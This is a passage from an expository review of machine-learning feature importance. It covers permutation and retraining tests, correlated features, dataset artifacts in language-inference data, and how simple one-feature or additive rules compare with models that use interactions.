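If the five sensors all measure the temperature of one room, the model depends entirely on that temperature, even though no single column passes either test. Shuffling the five columns as a block reveals this dependence, because accuracy falls to 50%.

Au and colleagues show how much the result depends on the test. They created three groups of ten features, in which group 2 was a near-copy of group 1 and group 3 was almost unrelated to both. The target was twice the quantity behind groups 1 and 2, plus the quantity behind group 3, plus a little noise. They trained a model on all three groups and measured each group's importance as a difference in error:

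| Test | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle the group | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Shuffle everything else | 6.04 | 5.90 | 1.76 |
| Retrain without the group | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Retrain on the group alone | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 |

Retraining without group 1 doesn't hurt performance because the new model gets the same information from group 2. Fisher and colleagues call this kind of measure "algorithm reliance" because it compares two models and doesn't show how much either one relies on the feature. A developer can use it to check whether a column is replaceable, but not whether the model already in use would fail if that column did.

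Conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among rows where the other features are similar, avoids unrealistic rows but can also greatly underestimate the importance of correlated features. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains that this happens because the method estimates the same quantity as dropping the feature and retraining. Ordinary permutation can instead overestimate the importance of correlated features. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, trained random forests on eight features, six of which were in correlated groups of three. Ordinary permutation ranked the two independent features last, and conditional permutation ranked them first. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, favour restricted methods because unrestricted shuffling makes a model extrapolate.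 A developer looking for hidden dependence still needs to shuffle correlated columns together, since a restricted shuffle of one column leaves its information available in the others.

Correlation can also make one feature look dominant by accident. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of highly correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (without ties) all at once. If two equally good training runs rely on the features in opposite orders of importance, a faithful ranking has to change between them. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

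Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another. When two columns are correlated, it overweights the one chosen first by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), according to one derivation, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is about 5. So one of two nearly interchangeable columns can receive most of the importance, and with a different random seed it could have been the other.

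Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importances from at least 25 retrained models, so that features whose ranking changes by chance from one model to the next come out about equal. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, found that combining the models' predictions first and then measuring importance once is more accurate. Both procedures describe what the data and the training method tend to produce, rather than the particular model that a developer is debugging.

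Grouping features can also show that a model's apparent dependence on them is not real. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) defines a group's importance as the average absolute value of its members' summed contributions. If a score contains 3x₁ − 3x₂ and the two features are nearly equal, each looks important alone, but their contributions nearly cancel, so the group has almost no importance.

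### Dependence in one region

Suppose a model classifies every chest scan from a portable machine as "ill" and uses the appearance of the lungs to classify all other scans. If 4% of scans come from portable machines, shuffling the machine type changes it for 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.7% of scans, so accuracy can fall by at most 7.7 points. Machine type therefore looks like a minor feature across the whole dataset, even though it alone determines the result for every portable scan.

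A developer can find this by running both tests on the portable scans separately. The replacement values have to come from the whole dataset, because shuffling machine type among portable scans would only swap one "portable" for another.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, propose a single number for a region of inputs R and a set of outputs B:

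PNS(R, B) = P(output in B, for inputs inside R) × P(output not in B, for inputs outside R)

If the model marks all portable scans and 20% of the others as "ill", the value is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A portable scan is then sufficient for an "ill" verdict but not necessary. However, this calculation uses whole inputs from each region, including everything that tends to accompany a portable machine. Hospitals use these machines for patients who are too sick to move, so a model that used only the lungs might also get a high value. Only changing the machine type while keeping the rest of the scan the same can show whether the model depends on the machine or the lungs.

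The smallest region is a single input. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of an input's characteristics that guarantees the decision, whatever the other characteristics are. The AND model answers "yes" only when A and B are both 1, so "A is 0" is a sufficient reason for "no", and so is "B is 0". If both are 0, neither is necessary, because changing one leaves the answer at "no". One feature is enough to settle the decision for three quarters of inputs, though neither feature dominates the model as a whole.

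Such guarantees rarely hold for real models, so *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) uses a probabilistic definition, in which a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values preserves the model's decision with at least a chosen probability δ.

### A fixed decision with a varying score

One feature can determine every decision while others still affect the score. Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, and a model computes the log-odds as 6A + B + C − 3 and answers "yes" if the probability is at least 50%. The model answers "yes" whenever A is 1 and "no" whenever A is 0, although B and C still change the probability.

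| A | B + C | Probability | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | no |
| 0 | 2 | 0.27 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0.99 | yes |

The decision always equals A, so A passes both tests on accuracy. If the label also equals A, randomizing B and C doesn't change the AUC either, since every "yes" case still ranks above every "no" case. Only the score comparison in Shah and colleagues' criterion shows that the model uses B and C.

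Whether this matters depends on how people use the output. If a clinic lowers the threshold to 20%, the decision for patients with A = 0 and B = C = 1 changes to "yes", and A no longer determines the decision. A clinic that treats its highest-scoring patients first is already using B and C. Anyone who claims that a model depends on a single feature therefore has to say whether they mean the score or the decision, and at which threshold.

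### What counts as one feature

The same model can pass or fail the tests depending on which list of features they use. For example, suppose a model has two independent standard normal columns, x₁ and x₂, and outputs "yes" when x₁ is positive. Shuffling x₁ gives 50% accuracy and shuffling x₂ gives 100%, so the model depends on x₁ alone. If the same data are stored as u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, the model outputs "yes" when u + v is positive. Its decisions are exactly the same, but neither column is now sufficient on its own, and shuffling either one gives 67% accuracy.

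Shah and colleagues applied a random rotation of this kind to synthetic data with 50 columns, so each feature in their experiments was a weighted sum of columns. Neural networks can likewise encode a concept as a weighted sum of many neurons' activity. A model that depends on one such concept may show only weak dependence on each neuron.

A single pixel is often too small to treat as a feature. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) does describe a network that classified an image as the digit 0 as long as three particular pixels stayed white, regardless of the rest. But a model that depends on the background of a photograph uses thousands of pixels and may not need any particular one. Shah and colleagues therefore also treated a whole block of an image as one feature. Single words have the same problem. A sentiment classifier might depend entirely on words of praise, yet shuffling "amazing"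 would affect only the few reviews that contain it.

Software often one-hot encodes a category in a table, replacing it with a yes-or-no column for each value. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept these columns together because a person's occupation would otherwise have received 15 separate attributions. Molnar and colleagues also suggest grouping readings from the same sensor, and grouping measurements of one quantity at different times.

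The purpose of the test can guide the choice of unit. For Hall's two concerns, drift and manipulation, the sensible unit is a set of inputs that can change or fail together, such as the readings from one sensor, the data from one supplier or the words in a phrase that a writer can insert.

### Why no share of importance marks the boundary

A simpler rule, such as "no feature may have more than half of the total importance", can't replace the two tests because it fails even on the toy models. If a developer measures importance by the average size of Shapley values, each feature gets 50% in both XOR and AND, though a feature is fully necessary in XOR and only partly necessary in AND. In the five-sensor model, each sensor gets 20%, though the model depends on one temperature.

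The share also changes with the measure. In Au and colleagues' experiment, group 1 has 38% of the total when they shuffle each group, 47% when they retrain on each group alone, and roughly zero when they retrain without group 1. Fisher and colleagues note that reliance can be a ratio or a difference, even for one test. Suppose shuffling a feature raises one model's error from 1% to 10%, and another's from 20% to 50%. The first model relies more on the feature by ratio (10 against 2.5), and the second by difference (30 percentage points against 9).

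Routine data preparation can also change the share. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained one person's income prediction before and after grouping ages into 12 ranges. The classifier and its decision stayed the same, but the SHAP value of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first to fifth place among the features.

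Patel's experiment suggests that such a large change in rank is unusual. Using coarser ages changed the decision for at most 5.8% of people and hardly changed the rankings. But in 45–94% of cases, depending on the grouping, the SHAP value of age changed by more than random variation would explain while the decision stayed the same. The same decision could therefore fall on either side of a cut-off based on the size of SHAP values.

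The two shuffled accuracies are easier to interpret if the developer reports them with the intact and fully shuffled accuracies and names the unit and the region tested. Someone must still decide how large a loss counts as a collapse, since a loss of ten points might be tolerable in a film recommender but not in a pneumonia detector.

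## The argument that decisions should rest on interactions

Two arguments support the claim that a model should not decide on the strength of one feature. One starts from the nature of the task, the other from what can happen to a model's inputs once it is in use. The argument from the task has three premises:

1. The correct label depends on features jointly, and no single feature carries information about it.
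2. So if a single feature correlates with the label in a dataset, the correlation comes from how people collected the data.
3. So a model that relies on this correlation will fail on data that people collected in another way.

The conclusion is that a model should base its decisions on interactions.

### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues formalized this argument. They call a task a competency problem if knowing any one feature leaves all the labels equally likely, so that p(y | xᵢ) is uniform for every feature xᵢ. With two labels, for example, each has a probability of 50% given the word "amazing" or any other word.

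XOR meets this definition, which requires every main effect to be zero so that the label varies only through interactions. AND does not meet it, even though its inputs also interact, because each input is informative alone.

The first premise rests on how language works. "Amazing" can appear under a negation, in a metaphor or as sarcasm, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word correlates with praise in a random sample of real reviews, but they regard this as a fact about how often people use words, which a machine can exploit without understanding anything. They also concede that a developer who only wants to classify film reviews accurately should exploit the correlation, which limits the argument considerably. The correlation is a problem for someone who wants a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment,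 or who wants to test whether a machine does.

The paper's data contain an exception to its premise. In "we ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words describe the eating, while in "we ate spaghetti with meatballs" they describe the spaghetti. The paper treats each pair of verb and preposition as one feature and checks how well it predicts which reading is right. For some pairs, the answer is nearly fixed. For example, a phrase with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have", except in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions. According to a footnote, such pairs are not artifacts, the paper's word for correlations that come from the way people made the dataset. So even in language, some simple features are legitimately informative.

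### How selective collection creates a correlation

To support the second premise, Gardner and colleagues model biased collection as rejection sampling. A collector draws a review from a source in which the word "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews. If the review contains "amazing" and is negative, the collector discards it with probability r and draws again. Every review that isn't discarded goes into the dataset.

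Take 1,000 drawn reviews that contain "amazing", of which 500 are positive. With r = 0.5, the collector keeps all 500 positive reviews and about 250 of the negative ones, so 500 of 750, or 67%, are positive. In general,

p(positive | "amazing") = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r)

The result is 50% when r is 0 and rises to 100% when r is 1. The redrawn reviews pass through the same filter, so they do not change the ratio. The word's overall frequency cancels out, so a given r distorts rare and common words equally.

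The paper offers rejection sampling as a first approximation to the outcome of many kinds of bias, including instructions that prime crowdworkers to use certain phrases. It does not claim that annotators literally work this way.

### Why larger datasets expose more artifacts

How can a developer tell whether r is above zero for a given word? Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of proportions:

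z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. The denominator is the typical size of chance fluctuations in p̂. It shrinks as n grows, while a biased p̂ stays near 1/(2 − r), so z grows with the square root of n.

With two labels, p₀ is 0.5. A strong bias (r = 0.5) gives p̂ = 0.667, and a slight one (r = 0.05) gives p̂ = 0.513. On average, the test then gives these values:

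| Examples with the word | z if r = 0.5 | z if r = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 105 | 8.1 |

A developer who tests 28,000 words at once needs a strict threshold, because some words will deviate a lot by chance. For a 1% risk of any false alarm across the vocabulary, the threshold is about 5. The strong bias crosses it after 225 examples and the slight one after about 38,000.

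Larger datasets have more artifacts because the paper defines an artifact as a statistically significant deviation, so the count rises with dataset size even if no single correlation becomes stronger. But a larger dataset probably also makes weak correlations easier for the training algorithm to detect, as it does for the developer. An excess of one percentage point is hard to distinguish from noise in 100 examples, but it is a usable signal in 100,000.

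### Single words in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis written by a crowdworker, and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). A single word should reveal little about how two sentences relate, yet a very large number of words crossed the threshold. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" were associated with contradiction, "outdoors" and "person" with entailment, and "vacation" and "competition" with neutral. Almost every example with "nobody" was a contradiction.

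Earlier studies had found many of these words by ranking them by strength of correlation, but that method misses frequent words with a small bias. In the z-test, "to" and "for" showed the strongest evidence of bias towards "neutral", and "there" showed the strongest evidence of bias towards "entailment". When the researchers cut the dataset to 24% of its size, far fewer words crossed the threshold, as the formula predicts.

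The researchers tested whether models pick up these biases by giving a language model trained on SNLI one-word inputs, with the other sentence left blank. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. A model trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, shifted by only 2.2 points for entailment.

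These shifts are real but modest, and they don't come close to showing that the model depends on a single feature. They also come from inputs that no user would write, and the paper warns that a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

A later experiment kept the sentences whole. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to rewrite examples so that a suspicious pattern disappeared but the correct label stayed the same, then measured how much a classifier's prediction changed. They tested ten patterns from MNLI, another inference dataset. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model trained more thoroughly, relied on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this pattern multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten.

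The same experiment on film reviews bears directly on "amazing". Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word patterns that strongly predicted sentiment in two review datasets, and BERT relied on none of them. They attribute this to the task, since words of praise correlate with positive labels because the labels measure praise. Another explanation is that an edit that removes a word of praise and keeps the review positive will often substitute another word of praise, so a model that merely counts such words would also pass. Although the result comes from a single training run, it shows that a strong correlation between one word and the label need not make a model depend on that word.

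### Correlations without biased collection

Eisenstein argues against the second premise with a small grammar in which every sentence names a food, continues with "was" or "was not", and ends with an adjective. Suppose that 10% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones contain "was not". A favourable adjective then appears in 90% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones. If the two kinds of sentence are equally common, a sentence with a favourable adjective has a 90% chance of being positive. This correlation exists because people usually say what they mean without a negation, and it arises even though no collector has discarded any sentences.

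The adjective and the negation are both uninformative only if exactly half of the positive sentences and exactly half of the negative ones contain "was not". The food must also be unrelated to the verdict. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, so Eisenstein concludes that real language will almost never satisfy the definition of a competency problem.

Part of this dispute is about the word "bias". Gardner and colleagues count the ordinary frequencies of words in reviews as bias, along with priming and prejudice. But on that broad reading, the second premise gives less support to the third. A correlation that exists only because of one team's instructions will vanish when another team collects the data, but one that exists because English speakers rarely negate their adjectives will turn up in almost any collection of reviews.

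Eisenstein also objects to the third premise, which treats all single-feature correlations as equally fragile. It is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. How often people use a word or construction can easily change from one source to another, while word meanings are fairly stable. Dataset builders therefore do best to focus on features like "pizza", which correlate with the label but do not affect it. Finding those features takes knowledge of the subject, because correlations alone do not distinguish "pizza" from "amazing".

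A model that uses only the adjective will still fail where negation is common, because the link between "amazing" and praise depends on negation being rare. The objection shows that a dataset with single-word correlations is not necessarily bad, and that a model may give weight to a single word.

### What balancing every feature would cost

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing the data until no word predicts the label, an obvious remedy if single-feature correlations are the problem, does either too little or too much.

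Their example of too little is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set is perfectly balanced. A model can score 100% in training either by learning what the words mean or by memorising the four pairs. A model that memorised the pairs labels "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess on "good" alone.

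The memorising model relies entirely on interactions and has still learned a shortcut. The conclusion therefore does not follow from the premises, because a model can use features jointly without using them in the right way.

To remove this shortcut, a developer would have to balance pairs of words as well. In the XOR example, each combination of A and B would need as many "yes" labels as "no" labels, so A and B would no longer predict the label. For longer texts, the developer would also have to balance triples and larger groups. Once every group up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the texts predict the labels no better than chance. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps enough signal to learn from.

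They also doubt that a fully balanced dataset is desirable. Texts leave most of their context unstated, and readers fill it in with defaults. Someone who asks who the US president is, without further context, wants to know the current one, but the answer is different if the conversation is about 2019 or the first season of *The West Wing*. Similarly, people are usually happy to receive a gift, though a particular person may not be. A model trained on fully balanced data would have no such defaults to use when context is missing. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default can do harm, and add that a model should sometimes decline to answer. They describe a sentiment classifier that was 99.99% confident that a review was positive, although the reviewer had said only that the film differed from what they expected, to their "great surprise".

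A model can have defaults and still respond to context. The classifier that uses both words treats "amazing" as praise unless "not" reverses it. When negation is rare, most of the variance in its output comes from the adjective's main effect, yet it is always right. In this example, other features only need to be able to override the default when they should, which is a weaker requirement than having decisions rest on interactions.

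### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turned these objections into a more precise rule. They describe each feature by two probabilities, both about the true label rather than about a model:

- **Probability of necessity:** the chance that the label would change if the feature changed, in examples that have both the feature and the label.
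- **Probability of sufficiency:** the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither.

The name of a film's director has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity for contradiction in many inference examples, because removing it removes the contradiction. Its probability of sufficiency is low, because adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence often produces something else. A model has to use the word, and goes wrong only if it ignores the other features that the label depends on. Joshi and colleagues make this argument against the view, which they attribute to Gardner and colleagues, that any reliance on a single feature is undesirable.

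They tested the distinction by erasing two features from a trained model's internal representation. One was a "!!" they had added to the end of some sentences. The other was word overlap, the extent to which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. Overlap is a known shortcut in this task, since models tend to answer "entailment" whenever it is high. But it is also necessary, because replacing a shared word with an unrelated one usually destroys the entailment. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy, while erasing overlap lowered it sharply, even on the examples where overlap points to the wrong answer.

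Another of their experiments complicates the third premise. Models that rely on overlap should fail on pairs with high overlap and no entailment. In HANS, a test set where every pair has complete word overlap, RoBERTa-large was right on 99.9% of the pairs with entailment and only 56.2% of those without. On MNLI's own pairs with high overlap and no entailment, it was right on 93.6%. HANS contains constructions rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences with "probably", so part of the failure may come from unfamiliar grammar. The shortcut is one of several possible causes when a model does badly on data collected differently.

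The argument from the task supports only a narrower rule. A model's reliance on a feature is a fault if the label does not depend on that feature, or if the model neglects other features that the label also depends on. To apply this rule, a developer has to know what the label depends on, and in some tasks the label depends almost entirely on one simple feature.

### The argument from fragility

The other argument doesn't depend on knowing how the task works, because any feature can fail after deployment. A sensor breaks, a hospital skips a test, the meaning of a customer code changes, or someone works out which input to manipulate. A model that depends on one feature fails when that feature does, while a model that uses several may still work. These worries led Hall to distrust the credit model's dependence on a single repayment column.

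In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) proposed a training method for classifiers that may lose features after training. Their examples include a camera whose pixels die one by one and a spam filter that relies on the word "hurricane", which may vanish from spam within weeks. To avoid guessing which features would fail, they trained for the worst case. For each training example, an imaginary opponent sets to zero the K features that help the classifier most.

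The classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature xⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds up the products and answers with the sign of the total. With y = +1 or −1 as the correct answer, the contribution of feature j to getting an example right is y·wⱼ·xⱼ. Ordinary training of this kind penalises any example whose contributions add up to less than 1. The robust version first subtracts the K largest contributions, whose sum is s:

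loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

Suppose two classifiers both give a positive example a total score of 4, one from feature contributions of 4, 0 and 0, and the other from contributions of 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Both have zero loss in ordinary training. If an opponent deletes the feature that contributes most, the scores fall to 0 and 2.5, and the losses become 1 and 0. Minimising the loss after deletion therefore pushes the classifier to spread its weight over more features.

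In a test with 20 artificial features, one of them much more informative than the others, the researchers deleted that feature from a growing share of the test examples. A standard classifier's error rose steadily, while the robust classifier's error stayed roughly constant. The robust classifier also lost less accuracy on pairs of handwritten digits when the researchers deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random. On a public spam dataset, it did better even with nothing deleted, possibly because the standard classifier had overfitted its 50 training emails.

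In the digit experiments, the researchers chose K using a separate set of examples with the same number of deleted pixels as the test images. In practice, a developer who doesn't know how many inputs will fail can't choose K this way.

More recently, *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) removed columns from 12 tabular datasets after training and filled the gaps with each column's average or most common value. Across 24 models, the loss of performance grew with the missing columns' total correlation with the target (the correlation between the two was 0.74). Removing the most predictive column generally reduced performance most, and removing a weak one sometimes improved it.

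In these tests, robustness to missing columns came with weaker performance on complete data. On two-class tasks with a fifth of the columns missing, accuracy fell by 7.6% for XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, and by 0.9% for a neural network called NODE. With all the columns present, XGBoost ranked third of the 24 models and NODE 22nd. NODE overtook XGBoost only when two fifths of the columns were missing.

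The case for spreading weight across features is stronger when inputs can be manipulated, because an attacker picks the feature that matters most. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, limited the size of the largest weight in a linear classifier. An attacker then has to alter more features to escape detection, and after enough changes the malware may no longer work. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) points out that spreading weight has a drawback, since classifiers with few non-zero weights are faster, smaller and easier to interpret.

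### Several features or interactions?

Suppose three signals each give the right yes-or-no answer 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. One model follows the first signal, and another takes a majority vote. The vote is right if all three signals are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Now let the first signal turn into random noise. The vote is right if both remaining signals are right, or if one is right and the noise happens to agree with it:

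0.8² + (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80

| | First signal only | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All signals work | 80% | 89.6% |
| First signal becomes noise | 50% | 80% |
| An attacker makes the first signal always wrong | 0% | 64% |

The vote performs best in every row without any interactions in its score. It adds the three signals, counting each "yes" as 1, and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds 1.5. For signals with independent errors like these, the best possible score in log-odds is also additive. Globerson and Roweis's robust classifier is a weighted sum too. The fragility argument therefore supports using several features, but that doesn't require interactions between them.

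Extra features can help even when they are spurious. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that combining models which rely on different spurious features reduces the risk of failure after a distribution shift, because the features go wrong in different ways. The benefit disappears if the features fail together, as five temperature sensors on one power supply would in a power cut.

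Spreading reliance also helps less when every input degrades a little. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010), a set of lecture notes in theoretical computer science, shows that a rule that copies one input is more stable under uniform random noise than a majority vote. With three independent fair coins as inputs and a 10% chance of flipping each, the copied answer changes 10% of the time and the majority 13.6% of the time. But a vote can lose slightly more accuracy to noise and still be well ahead of a single signal. If the three 80% signals each suffer 10% random flips, the single-signal model's accuracy drops from 80% to 74%, and the vote's from 89.6% to 83.2%.

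Interactions can make a model more fragile. A model that computes A XOR B needs both inputs. If each input has an independent 10% chance of failing, a model that needs one input fails 10% of the time and the XOR model 19% of the time. A model that needs the exact combination of ten such inputs fails 65% of the time. Tasks that require such combinations fit the definition of a competency problem most cleanly, so the task can be a reason to use interactions while fragility is a reason to avoid them. When the label is an XOR, dropping an input doesn't help, and the developer can protect the model only by measuring each input more than once.

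## Where the argument fails

The premise that no single feature carries information about the label came from work on language. Whether it holds for tables of measurements is an open question. A developer can test it by measuring how much accuracy a model loses when it can use only one feature, or can only add features up. Researchers have run versions of this test for decades, and the loss is often small.

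### Rules that use one feature

In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, Holte (1993) tested the most extreme restriction, a rule that uses only one feature. A program called 1R divides each feature's values into groups and gives each group the most common label among its training examples. It then keeps the feature whose rule makes the fewest training errors. Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading program of the time, which builds decision trees and can combine any number of features. Both learned from a random two thirds of each dataset and predicted the rest, and Holte averaged the results over 25 splits.

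Across 16 datasets, 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4 on average. Without the two datasets on which it did worst, the gap was 3.1 points. Seven of the 16 show the range:

| Dataset | Most common label | One feature (1R) | Decision tree (C4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris species | 33.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Party of US representatives, from their votes | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
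| Edible or poisonous mushrooms | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Thyroid disease | 95.2% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

The premise is false for the iris, voting and mushroom datasets. Even after Holte deleted the most informative vote from the voting data, a rule using only one of the remaining votes classified 86.8% of cases correctly.

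A small gap in accuracy can be misleading. On the thyroid data, the tree is only 1.9 points more accurate than 1R, but it eliminates two thirds of 1R's errors. On the breast cancer data, the gap is small mainly because neither program learned much, and 1R did worse than always predicting the most common class.

The chess endgames are a counterexample. C4's trees checked 4.5 features for the average position and up to 13 for the hardest, compared with an average of 2.3 across all the datasets. But the 32-point gap doesn't measure interactions alone, because a tree also gains from using several separate main effects.

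### When one cue decides as well as a weighted sum

A rule can also use one feature per decision without always using the same one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, studied such a rule, "take the best", on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess.
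2. If you know both, look at the most reliable cue. If one city has it and the other doesn't, choose the city that has it and stop.
3. Otherwise move to the next most reliable cue, and guess if you run out.

A cue's reliability is the share of the pairs it separates that it gets right. Being the national capital is 100% reliable but separates only 2% of pairs. Having a football team in the top league is 87% reliable and separates 30%.

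Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who knew different amounts about the 83 largest cities and nine cues, and tested them on all 3,403 pairs of cities. On average, the take-the-best heuristic was right 65.8% of the time, and multiple regression, which weights and adds all the cues, was right 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up 5.9 of a possible 20 pieces of information per decision. The comparison doesn't show which method would do better on new cities, because the regression weights came from the same cities used in the test.

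The two methods agree so often because a weighted sum must often favor the same option as its first cue. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) examines the conditions for this. The simplest is dominance, where one option is at least as good as the other on every feature and better on at least one. That option then has the higher weighted sum under any set of positive weights.

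Cumulative dominance is weaker and requires knowing only the order of the weights. Şimşek's example compares a pile of six one-dollar, four fifty-cent and two ten-cent coins with a pile of three, five and one. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but the first has more dollar coins (6 to 3), more of the two largest coins combined (10 to 8) and more coins overall (12 to 9). The first pile is therefore worth more, whatever the coins' exact values, as long as a dollar coin is worth more than a fifty-cent coin and a fifty-cent coin more than a ten-cent coin.

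The last condition concerns the weights themselves. They are non-compensatory if each is larger than all the smaller ones put together, as with 4, 2 and 1. With yes-or-no features, the later cues then can't outvote the first one that separates the options. Suppose city P has only a football team, while city Q has a train station and a university:

| Weights (team, station, university) | P | Q | Weighted sum picks | First cue picks |
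| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | P | P |
| 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 5 | Q | P |

The second set of weights is compensatory, but the second and third cues outweigh the first only if both favour the other city. If the three cues are independent and each is present in half the cities, this happens in one pair out of 32.

Real data behave much like this example. In 51 datasets with features reduced to yes or no, an average of only 17% of the fitted linear models per dataset had non-compensatory weights. Yet choosing by the first cue that differed between two options gave the same answer as the full sum in 93% of pairs. With the original numeric features, the two methods agreed in 83% of pairs, and the one-cue rule averaged 93.5% of the linear rule's accuracy, though only about half in the worst dataset.

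Şimşek's benchmark was a weighted sum, so these results show how often one cue can replace several, but not how a single cue or the weighted sum would compare with a model that uses interactions.

### When adding is enough

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even the weights in a sum can matter surprisingly little. An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights nobody has optimised. They can be equal, for example, or random apart from their sign. The developer only has to put the features on a common scale and know which direction of each one points to a higher outcome. Dawes compared the predictions of such models with the true outcomes, using correlations:

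| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

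The ellipses are the most instructive case because the formula for their values contained only products of features. Experimenters valued each ellipse at ij + jk + ik, where i is its size, j its eccentricity and k its greyness. The sum i + j + k still has a correlation of 0.97 with this value.

The functional ANOVA decomposition explains why. Suppose i, j and k are independent and each takes the values 1 to 7 equally often, giving each a mean of 4 and a variance of 4. The main effects then have a total variance of 12 × 4² × 4 = 768, and the interactions have 3 × 4² = 48. The main effects therefore account for 768/816 = 94% of the variance, and the correlation with the sum is the square root of that, 0.97. If the scales instead run from −3 to 3, the means are zero, so the main effects and the correlation with the sum are also zero.

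Raising i always raises the value on the first pair of scales, because its slope, j + k, is positive there, but on the second pair the slope changes sign. Dawes's condition for linear models to work is that higher values of each feature go with higher outcomes, whatever values the other features take. So an additive model can approximate many interactions well, but it fails on crossovers such as negation.

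A weighted sum of features can also predict an outcome that each feature predicts poorly alone, so weak single features are not evidence for an interaction. Dawes describes a study of 42 couples that compared how often they made love with how often they argued. Only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, but all 12 unhappy couples did. In a later sample of 27 people, the difference between the two rates correlated 0.40 with happiness, while neither rate alone had a statistically significant correlation with it.

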